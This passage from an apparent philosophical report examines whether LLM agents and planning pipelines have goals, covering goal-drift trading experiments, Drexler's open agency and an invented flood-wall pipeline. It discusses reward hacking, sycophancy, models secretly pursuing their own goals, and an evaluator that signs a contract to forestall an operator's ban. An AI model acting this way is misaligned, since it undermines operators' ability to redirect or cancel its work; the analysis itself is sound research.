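2. The model scores the entries for importance and picks out those that bear on the present situation.
3. From time to time, the program asks the model for general conclusions about the inhabitant's values and relationships, and adds these to the stream.
4. The program gives the model the important memories, and the model writes a plan for the next day.
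5. The plan goes into the stream too, and determines what the inhabitant does unless events lead the model to revise it.

One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. He spends the day asking people for their votes, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances. The model that generates this behavior retains nothing about Sam between calls.

In this report's terms, the observations are records and the plans are directives, although both are entries in the same stream. If someone changed Sam's goal overnight to opening a bakery, the next call would still receive many sentences about an election.

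Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, review many such systems and explain the systems' success with an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, much like Hutchins's point about speed bugs. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognizing it on the page. Similarly, a stored project history spares the model from reconstructing the past. Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers for the insight that designers can choose where to draw the line between an agent and its environment, and that the choice affects performance. But they decline to endorse the stronger claims about what a mind consists of. This seems wise, because an engineer who held the embedded view would have the same reasons to build the same harness.

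### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the stronger case in 2023. A language agent, they argue, has files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program determines what each list does: it adds summaries of the agent's observations to the beliefs, and prompts the model for a plan that serves the desires in light of those beliefs. We can therefore predict the agent's behaviour from its beliefs and desires, as we do a person's.

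They think this makes such agents easier to align, meaning to give the goals that people intend, for three reasons. The first is that rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. Researchers once tried to teach a program to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, people can simply write that the red brick should be on top of the blue one.

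Their second reason is that a program trained by reward can mistake a means for an end. In one experiment, a program that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting more keys than it could use. A language agent can work out that the extra keys are useless. The third reason is that people can read the agent's goals and plans, which lets them catch a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out.

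Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this matters by starting from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's figures for the risk that people lose control of a very capable AI, with catastrophic results. His four conditional probabilities multiply to about 10%:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If language agents make the first and third factors ten times smaller and halve the second, the product falls to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, it falls to about 1.9%. The arithmetic is correct, but the philosophers chose the size of each reduction by judgement, so the result can't support that judgement.

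The argument about rewards is also incomplete, because writing the goal in English moves some of the problem of designing rewards into the model that interprets the goal. An agent told to stack bricks doesn't need a reward designed for that task, but the model that interprets the instruction still had to be trained. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves report that training on human approval tends to make language models sycophantic, so that their answers vary with what they predict the user will think.

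### What fixes the meaning of a stored goal

One objection is that the sentence about the bricks is a goal of stacking bricks only because the model understands it that way. A model that understood the same file differently would pursue something else, so the file alone can't be the agent's desire.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the architecture enforces the role of each text. A sentence counts as a desire because the program always presents it to the model as something to plan for. They add that human planning also depends on neural connections that nobody can interpret, yet we still explain people's actions by their reasons.

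The answer partly works, because a harness can ensure that the goal appears in every prompt and that only an approved plan reaches the tools. But once the prompt is assembled, the goal is one passage among many, and the harness can't control how much it influences the model. How well a sentence fills the role of desire that the architecture assigns it therefore depends on the model. Perrier and Bennett warn that the goal's influence can weaken as more text accumulates around it.

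A related worry is that the model might have a goal of its own and, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, write a plan that secretly serves that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. And because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term goal of its own only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

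The first half of that reply doesn't fit many agents. In the trading experiments described below, for instance, the prompt gives the model the role of a portfolio manager and tools for buying and selling stocks. The second half is right about schemes that depend on remembering something, such as which guest the model had lied to, but it is less convincing about a constant preference. A model that always favours plans that give it more computing power can do so without notes, because it will have the same preference on the next call.

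### Digital Andy

Clark has also considered whether a language model could have an extended mind. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe "Digital Andy", a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. Another program converted each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, an app converts it the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs, and puts them in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 model.

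The system looks much like Otto with his notebook. The model answered "Who is Otto?" by describing the man in the thought experiment when it had the paragraphs, but remarked on the name's Germanic origins when it didn't.

However, the researchers found two problems with the comparison. When they withheld the paragraphs but asked the model to impersonate Clark, it still identified Otto correctly, so its training must already have included some of the material. They call this first problem the redundancy problem, and they don't consider it fatal. If paper is ever part of someone's thinking, it is part of it when she multiplies 777 by 999 on paper, even if she could have done so in her head. The comparison depends on whether the model uses the paragraphs, and its better answers suggest that it does. For example, it could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only with a search by paragraph.

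The other problem is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app looks up the paragraphs before the model receives anything. Smart and colleagues ask why the app should then count as part of Digital Andy's extended system, rather than Digital Andy as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them weigh the agency problem differently. Newer systems may avoid this problem by letting the model decide when to search.

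The factory's proposer is in Digital Andy's position because the control program always supplies the task file. If an engineer let the model decide when to open the file, it would be closer to Otto as far as facts are concerned, but there would be a difficulty about goals. A model that hasn't read its task needs a reason to look for it. That reason would have to come from its training or another instruction, so the model must already have at least one directive, or something that functions as one, before it can choose to consult the rest.

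### Whether speed makes a store part of the agent

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) propose a different condition, speed. They treat Clark and Chalmers's requirements that the notebook be constantly and easily available as a limit on lookup time. A lookup takes about 110 milliseconds in a cloud store but only about a tenth of a millisecond in a store that runs inside the agent's own program. The agent can therefore consult the second kind at every step of its reasoning. They hold that a store this fast is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, and becomes part of it if the program actually consults it.

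They put the condition in a formula. Let *r* be the time that one reasoning step takes, *c* the time that one lookup takes, and β the largest share of the total time that a designer will spend on memory. If the agent makes *f* lookups per step, they take *fc* out of a total of *r* + *fc*. Setting *fc* = β(*r* + *fc*) and solving for *f* gives

*f* = β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c*

Suppose a step takes one second and memory may use a tenth of the time. A cloud store with an online service to encode each query takes about 312 milliseconds per lookup, so *f* is 0.36 and even one lookup per step would exceed the limit. With everything on the same machine, a lookup takes 0.117 milliseconds and the agent can make about 950 per step.

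In an experiment meant to show that speed affects results, models worked through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded repeats of earlier ones. The models could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, a guard program searched the store for an earlier match, but its searches could take only 100 milliseconds in total per round of six alerts. With the fast store, the models investigated none of the 12 repeats. Adding 30 milliseconds to each search raised the average number of repeats investigated to between 4.0 and 4.4, and adding 110 milliseconds raised it to 7.2, because the guard no longer had time for any search.

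The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one about minds. The store gave the same answers at every speed, and delay did harm only by preventing searches. In a much simpler setup, the program copied the store's contents into the prompt once at the start of each round. This averaged 0.4 to 0.6 repeats, which was statistically indistinguishable from the fast guard, although copying can't catch a repeat that arises within a round.

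Khan and Lipizzi show that speed isn't sufficient either. They gave agents a fast store for a trip-planning task with five requirements to remember. The agents saved many near-duplicates but read the store only once, through a window of eight entries, and recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 requirements on average. When the program silently discarded duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, with no change in speed.

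Speed also isn't necessary for a store to be part of a mind, if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto. Khan and Lipizzi classify his notebook as long-term memory because it takes seconds to consult. So on their account, speed distinguishes two kinds of memory but doesn't determine what is part of the agent. They also accept that a store too slow for one agent could be working memory for a slower thinker. In reply to Adams and Aizawa, they grant that measuring a store's speed could never show that it is part of a cognitive process. They claim only that a fast store plays the same role in the system as the context does.

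Reading speed hardly seems to matter for goals. If someone added a one-second delay whenever the factory's control program read the task file, the pipeline would still build the same factory under the same instruction, so it would be strange to conclude that the delay had moved the goal out of the pipeline.

Khan and Lipizzi also reach the opposite conclusion from Smart and colleagues about very similar arrangements. In the alert task, the guard program searches the store without a request from the model. Khan and Lipizzi count this in favour of the store being part of the agent, because the search is certain to happen. Smart and colleagues count the app's automatic search against Digital Andy. Most of the disagreement arises because Khan and Lipizzi are discussing the model and its program together, while Smart and colleagues are discussing the model. An automatic lookup connects the store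 to the whole system, but the model only receives the results.

### The same weights in every call

There is a rival explanation for an agent's steadiness that doesn't involve its files, namely the tendencies that fixed weights carry into every call.

A reader who commented on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post came close to this point. The reader wrote that people have beliefs and desires in the connections of their brains as well as any they write down, while language agents would have only the written versions, and asked how much text can capture. This contrast seems too sharp, because a language model's weights may well contain a preference for being helpful or for avoiding harm, even though they contain no record of the election in Smallville. Such preferences can conflict with a written goal, and editing the file doesn't remove them.

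Researchers can in principle separate the effects of the weights and the text by changing either the model or the text and keeping the other fixed. Any behaviour that persists is probably due to the one they kept. Some recent experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, come close to doing this.

### Trading under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund, one at a time. They used a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, to tell the model either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails that pressured it to pursue the opposite goal but never directly ordered it to.

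The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scored 0.2 for drift. They ran each setting 20 times. With a plain statement of the goal, average drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

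The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities developers train models to have. An email about helping pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. This is some evidence that a disposition in the weights was competing with the goal in the text.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for a set period and then return to low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for its purchases in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal.

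Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the history in the context. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the goal explains little of it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of strings grew. This suggests agents copy the pattern of what they appear to have done, although most of the correlations behind that conclusion weren't statistically significant.

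They also had two of the models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini kept to the goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than when it continued its own. Claude made some wrong purchases after GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. But a large gap between the models remained whichever history they continued. Most of the individual differences weren't significant, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that both the text and the weights affected how well the models kept to the goal.

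### Taking over a history that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models and a clear prompt. Their score depends on what the agent currently holds. If *S* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*

An agent with $70 million in the right stocks and $30 million in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and it can bring its score back to zero by selling the wrong ones.

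Left to themselves for 30 rounds of pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero. The researchers then gave them the history of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profit, and had them continue it for ten more rounds. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, after which the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. They ran the tests ten times for each model:

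| Model | After taking over the drifted history | After the researchers reversed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning version | Usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
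| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Did not switch |

The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed to switch when its goal was reversed.

In the first test, every model received the same goal and the same history, so the differences between them must come from the models and their settings. But Qwen3-235B behaved well with its own history and badly with GPT-4o mini's, so the text mattered too. Knowing only the weights or only the stored goal would not have been enough to predict the result.

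The second test bears on the claim that we can find out what an agent wants by reading its files. After the change, the system prompt gave the goal as low emissions, but two of the models were still pursuing profit. The rest of the context would have revealed this, because it contained 15 rounds of buying for profit. The models used this record of past actions as though it were an instruction to carry on. Judged by how it was used, the record had partly become a directive, although nobody had written it as one.

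A model's obedience to its system prompt, as Menon and colleagues measured it, is a poor guide to whether the model will inherit drift. Their test followed the system prompt with a user message that demanded the opposite goal. The two GPT-5 models obeyed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually obeyed the user. Qwen3-235B was second only to the GPT-5 models, even though it drifted badly elsewhere.

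The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to go by medical need. After a takeover under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio, or that the models may already prefer some values to others. They ran each of these tests only five times, and every task offered only two opposed goals. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

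A pipeline that starts each cycle with a fresh context avoids part of the problem, because the model receives no long series of its own replies to copy. The problem could return if the control program supplied a detailed log of past work, and engineers have good reasons to include one.

But a fresh context wouldn't remove everything an earlier agent leaves behind. In another version of the trading task, GPT-4o mini spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal of reducing emissions. It continued for ten more rounds after it should have returned to pursuing profit, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the right goal and spent each quarter's new money on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks GPT-4o mini had bought, even though the prompt required them to use the whole budget. Deleting the conversation would have removed GPT-4o mini's example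 but left those stocks in the portfolio.

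## A planning pipeline that keeps finishing what it finds half built

The models that took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio mostly left its old stocks alone. Half-finished work can influence a model's plans more than that if it makes finishing the best next step, even when the prompt never mentions the project. This would be a problem for Drexler's open agency, which relies on operators being able to redirect it through its prompts.

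### Goals as prompts, and tasks with limits

Drexler also contrasts open agencies with unitary agents on points other than the defence of goals. People may have only one chance to set the goals of a unitary agent powerful enough to dominate, but they can keep directing and improving an agency's many systems. A unitary agent with an open-ended goal may secretly plan to gain power, while an agency's tasks have limits on time and money. An agency's plans also have to be clear enough for the next component to carry out, and he considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

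He has since explained, in the essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), why he doesn't expect AI systems to have drives like an animal's by default. He argues that animals protect themselves because evolution selected whole organisms that survived. Developers adjust a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival isn't one of those tasks. He calls the default result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He describes the plans such systems write as "information artifacts, not commitments", and says that systems can pool what they learn over time without forming a lasting self that wants to go on existing.

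A stateless proposer fits this description well. Of the twenty plans it writes in a morning, the evaluator rejects nineteen, and the one it accepts doesn't bind anyone the next day. But by then the executor has carried out part of that plan, and work such as poured concrete is expensive to remove.

The limits on tasks leave a similar gap. *The Platform*, another essay in the same series, says that even writing a plan that spans decades and uses vast resources is "a bounded, episodic task", which a model can do without goals of its own. This seems right about writing the plan, but the project can run for as long as successive plans continue it. If each cycle may spend £1 million, ten cycles may spend £10 million, and a component without memory can't track the total. A limit on the whole project requires a ledger in the world state. Drexler's scheme includes budgets and accountability, so it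 would probably have one. But a ledger helps only if somebody has decided which expenses belong to the same project, which is hard when nobody has named the project.

A commenter on Drexler's original post raised the broader objection that dividing a system into parts doesn't guarantee that people can easily redirect it. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The commenter also asked what prevents engineers from giving a unitary agent limits on time and money. Nothing seems to, so the limits are a weak reason to prefer agencies. The comparison with corporations is less convincing, because employees have memories and careers to protect, and a stateless component has neither. An ant colony is a closer comparison, because trails and nests that outlast individual ants help keep the colony going.

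The reader concluded that one has to examine particular designs. Drexler can accept this, because he claims only that some ways of organizing capable AI keep it steerable. A note in *The Resource Frame* even acknowledges that design choices can create "persistent goal-maintenance", which he regards as a risk that better designs can reduce.

### How half-finished work gets into a plan

Some researchers inspired by Drexler divide agency into four capacities: having goals, being able to act, understanding the situation, and planning. Someone making tea has all four. She wants tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that she needs to go downstairs. But different people or systems can also supply these capacities. A client may get plans from a coach, and a doctor may do all the planning and acting for a patient in a coma, who contributes only the goals. The researchers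 argue that a system could supply good plans without having goals of its own, but warn that developers may struggle to build a strong planner without accidentally giving it some.

A planning pipeline gets its goal from the task statement and its understanding of the situation from the description of the world state. The proposer and evaluator plan, and the executor acts. An operator who wants to know what the pipeline is trying to do will naturally read the task statement, but she may find nothing wrong with it, because the half-finished work enters through the description of the world state.

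Drexler mentions that a prompt for a planning model might include sketches or precedents that suggest what kind of plan the user wants. A half-built wing in a site description could act as an unintended sketch, and the proposer might include the wing in all its plans. The evaluator could then do little to remove it. A commenter on Drexler's post calculated that choosing one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what the chooser wants, while a plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes. By the same calculation, choosing one of twenty plans conveys about 4.3 bits, and if all twenty include the wing, none of those bits can be used to reject it.

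The other influence is that finishing something takes less work when part of it already exists. Even without any such suggestion, an evaluator that weighs work against benefits perfectly will therefore favour half-finished projects. A small invented example shows how much difference this can make.

### Ten sections of flood wall

A town uses a pipeline to choose and carry out public works. One possible project is a flood wall of ten sections, which cost 1 each (say, £1 million). The complete wall is worth 12, but an incomplete one is worth nothing because water comes through the gap. Every morning the proposer submits a plan to finish the wall and a plan for a new rival project, such as resurfacing a road, with a net value of 3. The evaluator scores each plan by the finished project's value minus what the town still has to spend on it. If the wall plan scores higher, the executor builds one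 section that day.

Let *k* be the number of sections already standing. The town still has to pay for 10 − *k* sections, so the score for finishing the wall is

12 − (10 − *k*) = 2 + *k*

With no sections standing, the wall scores 2 and the pipeline picks the rival plan. The same thing happens the next morning, so the wall never gets started. With one section standing, the two plans tie at 3, and with two or more, the pipeline picks the wall.

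Suppose an operator once ordered two sections to try out a supplier and then deleted the order. The next morning the wall scores 4 against the rival's 3, so the executor builds a third section. That raises the next day's score to 5. The wall's lead over the rival grows from 1 to 8 once nine sections stand, and after eight mornings the wall is complete. No component or file held any record of the operator's order.

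The evaluator ignores the 2 that the operator has already spent and counts only what remains, so it isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people treat money already spent as a reason to continue. If the first morning's rival had been worth 5, the pipeline would have chosen it over the wall. Each choice is correct by the evaluator's standard, but the whole wall costs 10 and is worth 12, so the town gains only 2, less than it would get from a single rival project.

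The project can start without an operator. Suppose that one morning the only rival plan scores 1. The wall scores 2, so the executor builds one section. The next day the rivals score 3 again, which ties them with the wall now that it has a section. If the evaluator breaks ties by tossing a coin, it may choose a rival for a few days, but the section is still there each morning. The chance that the pipeline hasn't built a second section after ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, and once it has built that section, it keeps going.

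An obvious complaint is that the evaluator ignores time. If each rival takes one day, finishing the wall means giving up 10 − *k* rivals worth 3 each. An evaluator that took this into account would choose the wall only if

2 + *k* > 3 × (10 − *k*)

which is true only when *k* is more than 7. The operator's two sections would then have no effect, but eight would. A more far-sighted evaluator would therefore need more of the wall to be standing before it continued, but it too would finish a wall that it would never have started.

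### Building first to steer the planner

Someone who understands the pipeline's scoring could exploit it. A contractor who sells wall sections might give the town two. If the gift costs him 2, he comes out ahead as long as he makes more than 0.25 in profit on each of the remaining eight. He wouldn't have to change the prompt or give any component false information about the site.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrate the same problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a society would prefer that nobody build there, but would want to protect any houses that were built. If the government always does what is best in the current situation, people can predict that it will build dams and levees once the houses exist. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. The government makes no mistake at any step, but the outcome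 is one it didn't want.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to follow a rule chosen in advance, such as a law against building on the flood plain. The town could tell its pipeline to score any unapproved project as if none of it had been built. The wall would then score 2, and the contractor would have no reason to make his gift. But if two sections are already standing, the rule makes the town give up a plan worth 4 for one worth 3. The rule also has to be in the task statement or the evaluator's fixed design, because a stateless planner can't carry a decision to ignore gifts from one run to the next. The world state must also include a record of what somebody approved.

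Their argument depends on people being able to anticipate the policy. If the two sections are left over from an honest test, nobody is exploiting the pipeline, and finishing the wall may be what the town would want.

### With and without a written order

Now suppose the task file contains an order to finish the flood wall, and the components obey it whatever the scores are. The rival is still worth 3. There are four situations to compare:

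| Written order | Sections standing | Score for finishing | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 | 8 | Builds the seventh section |
| Absent | 6 | 8 | Builds the seventh section |
| Present | None | 2 | Starts rebuilding the wall |
| Absent | None | 2 | Chooses the rival |

The order affects what the pipeline does only when no sections are standing. If an operator deletes the order when six are standing, a seventh still goes up the next morning. She would be wrong to conclude that the pipeline had ignored her, or that it had acquired a goal of its own and was defending it.

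Once six sections are standing, the order is only one of two sufficient reasons for the construction, and watching the site won't reveal the other. Someone who reads the order while the wall is going up could just as easily make the opposite mistake and think the order alone explains the construction.

Only severe damage to the wall can distinguish the two reasons. Without the order, a flood that left two of the six sections would only delay the work, because the score would still be 4. If the flood left one section, the plans would tie. The pipeline would clearly abandon the wall only if no sections were left. The Kubernetes controller, by contrast, replaces lost copies of a program however many are missing, because the target is still stored.

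The operator can run the proposer and evaluator without the executor and give them a description in which no wall exists, so she doesn't have to wait for a flood. She could also add a rival plan that scores 9. With six sections standing, the pipeline would choose that rival over a wall that scores 8 if there were no order, but it would keep building if the order were in place.

The example partly supports Drexler's claim that planning models respond to goals as prompts. If the operator replaces the order with "Do not build the flood wall", the pipeline stops the next morning with six sections standing, and nothing resists her. But deleting a goal is different from giving a contrary one, and to forbid the wall she has to know that the pipeline will otherwise build it.

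### Whether the wall is a goal or a means

If finishing the wall were a goal of the pipeline in its own right, it should affect some choice that the scores alone don't explain. Without the order, the pipeline makes no such choice. Anyone who knows the scoring rule, the rivals and the number of sections can predict what it will do every morning.

People also give up goals that become too expensive, but they can still prefer those goals to alternatives with the same cost and benefit. A woman who dreams of sailing around the world may stop planning the trip when her boat sinks, but the trip still matters more to her than other holidays that would cost as much and give her as much pleasure. The pipeline has no such preference for the wall. If the town replaced the six sections with part of a bridge that had the same remaining cost and the same value when complete, the pipeline would finish the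 bridge. If the town had both, the pipeline would choose between them at random.

The wall is better described as a means to a standing aim, which is to choose whatever has the highest net value. That aim is the same every morning because it is part of the evaluator's fixed design, much as a model's weights carry its tendencies into every call. The aim explains why the pipeline doesn't start the wall from nothing, why it continues once there are two sections, and why it stops after a bad enough flood.

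The wall can be a means and its construction can still be state-driven persistence, because the sections already built make the wall the best means. It is still an open question whether the standing aim belongs to the pipeline or to the town that chose the scoring rule.

Ferrero (2012) argues in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that even for a person, a long project doesn't require a remembered intention. He imagines ideal agents who can think through any decision instantly and with full information. As long as the reasons for a project remain, they can work out each next step "whether or not they remember their prior intentions". The pipeline is a rough version of such an agent, but it has only the information in the description. If a survey missed the six sections, the pipeline would choose the rival even though most of the wall was standing.

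Ferrero is mainly interested in activities that an agent pursues as a whole. The agent takes each step because she understands and approves of the entire activity, not because the effects of earlier steps goad her into it. She also expects to take the later steps in the same way. The pipeline does surprisingly well on this expectation about later steps. A third section of the wall is useless by itself, so today's plan makes sense only if later planners continue the wall. Today's planner can work out that they will, because each new section raises the score, so it doesn't need a promise from anyone.

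It is harder to say whether the earlier steps goad the pipeline. Ferrero discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's search for a rational pressure to stick to one's intentions that is more than a "snowball effect" of earlier actions. The pipeline is under no such pressure, since it continues only because two sections of the wall are already standing. But Ferrero also allows that earlier steps can help create a good case for continuing. Two usable sections are a good reason to prefer this wall to one that doesn't exist yet, and a human planner with an excellent memory would count them too.

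Most people can't reconsider everything every morning. Ferrero therefore treats an ordinary intention as a summary of earlier thinking, which it can be irrational to reopen without a good reason. Engineers might build something similar into the pipeline to save money. After the evaluator chose the wall, the control program would record the decision and skip the comparison on later mornings unless something important changed. Now suppose six sections are standing and a rival worth 9 turns up. The rival is better by 1, but the comparison needed to find that out would cost 2. The pipeline follows the recorded decision and builds the seventh section.

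Here the filed decision explains why the pipeline continues with the wall. The scores don't, since a fresh comparison would have favoured the rival plan. This makes a much stronger case than before that the pipeline intends to finish the wall, though the intention would last only as long as the file. Ferrero's rule about keeping intentions doesn't require anyone to readopt a forgotten one, and a pipeline that lost the file would compare the plans again.

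None of these versions of the pipeline stops its operators from cancelling the wall. But an evaluator that took their future decisions into account could favour an early contract, like the one the factory's proposer might suggest to prevent a cancellation. Suppose six sections are standing and the town council will probably ban the wall tomorrow, which would leave only a rival worth 3. A contract signed today for the last four sections would add 1 to the cost but make the ban impractical. An evaluator that assumed the council would do nothing would reject the extra expense, but one that expected the ban would score the contract at 7 and choose it, even though nobody had ordered it to finish the wall. Drexler's limits on tasks would help here, since an executor allowed to buy only one section at a time couldn't sign the contract.

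## Tests for saying that the whole pipeline has a goal

A pipeline that signs a contract to get ahead of a ban appears to have the flood wall as a goal, yet its scoring rule fully explains why it signed. Whether the pipeline can still be said to have a goal depends on what having a goal requires, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed standards that differ greatly in strictness.

### Goals that help to predict

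The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that whether a system has a mental state depends on whether it can be interpreted as having it. The attribution has to compete with predictions based on the system's physical make-up and on what its designers built it to do.

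*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) compares mental states to the "gliders" in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid. One can predict the grid by working out every square at every step, but following the glider is much quicker. Dennett counts a pattern as real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail.

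By this standard, "the pipeline wants the flood wall" does badly, because it fails whenever too little of the wall is standing. "The pipeline wants the highest net value" is right every morning, but so is the scoring formula, which fits on one line, so the desire adds nothing to it. Keeling and Street accept a similar point about a model told only "You are a pirate". The instruction and the model's training to predict text may explain its pirate talk as well as a pirate's psychology would.

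If a language model scored the plans, there would be no one-line formula for the scores, and describing the pipeline as having a goal might be by far the shortest way to predict its plans. Two pipelines could then behave identically, yet only the one with the more complicated evaluator would count as having a goal. This seems odd if a goal is a fact about behaviour. A follower of Dennett can answer that the test was always comparative, so a pipeline doesn't count as having a goal if another explanation of its behaviour is better.

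The predictions also require a stable pattern of behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein's central question about action is whether a language model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the model's behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-desire" if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as the behaviour of something with that desire. This is the interpretivist's condition, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and leaves open whether quasi-desires are real desires. Engineers can use the term to discuss a pipeline's goals without first settling what a mind is.

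The Kubernetes cluster plausibly has a quasi-desire for three copies. It is less clear that the pipeline has a quasi-desire for the wall, because almost any behaviour fits some desire. A pipeline that did nothing all week could count as wanting to do nothing. A great deal therefore depends on what counts as "appropriate". Chalmers replies to a related worry, that language models behave too erratically, by saying that a core of consistency is enough. The pipeline shows rather little consistency about the wall, since the apparent desire disappears along with the sections.

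### Attitudes of the group's own

In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than a useful interpretation of the group as an agent. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarizes their view, a group can be an agent in its own right when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share the group's beliefs or desires.

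A pipeline's records could do the representing, its directives the motivating, and its components the processing. But the Kubernetes cluster also has a status, a spec and a controller, so the requirement is demanding only if the attitudes have to be the group's own. A well-known puzzle about majority voting gives an idea of how they could be. Suppose three evaluators vote on a wall that the town should build only if the ground is firm and the money is available:

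| | Is the ground firm? | Is the money available? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Third evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the control program files the majority view on every question, the file will contain contradictory answers. The program could instead take votes on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third from the results. The file would then contain "build", and if the next morning's components acted on it, the pipeline would be acting on a judgement that two of its three evaluators reject.

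The judgement produced by the voting rule is a fair candidate for an attitude of the pipeline's own, although engineers wrote the rule and the judgement may still serve the town's purposes. The half-built wall isn't a candidate, because it neither represents nor motivates anything.

### A causal definition

Jørgensen and colleagues use a stricter prediction test. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single rational agent predicts what the group does *and* still predicts it when somebody intervenes.

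Their definition starts with individuals. Every part of a system follows some rule that fixes how it responds to its inputs. Let *c* be any setting of all the other rules and *d*(*c*) the rule that the candidate agent follows in that setting. The candidate is an agent with utility *U*, under the simplest notion of rationality, if

*d*(*c*) maximizes E[*U* | *d*, *c*] for every *c*

E is the expected value. Whatever the rest of the world is like, the candidate follows the rule that gets it the highest expected *U* there.

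This is too easy to satisfy if *U* can be anything, since even a brick maximizes a utility that is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are at least two settings in which it responds differently to the same inputs. The Kubernetes controller fails this requirement. If a fault meant that every attempt to create a copy destroyed one, a system whose goal was to have three copies would stop trying. The controller would keep calculating how many copies were missing and trying to create them, because its rule doesn't depend on the effects of its actions.

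Getting from a detailed model of individuals to a simple model of the group requires two translations. One turns the detailed model's values into the simple model's values, and the other turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

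Their simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The system as a whole seems to aim at reward, although neither part does.

Suppose the actor chooses between two steel suppliers. The first delivers on time with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.9 if the steel is on time and 0.1 if it is late. An accurate critic predicts:

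- First supplier: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- Second supplier: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

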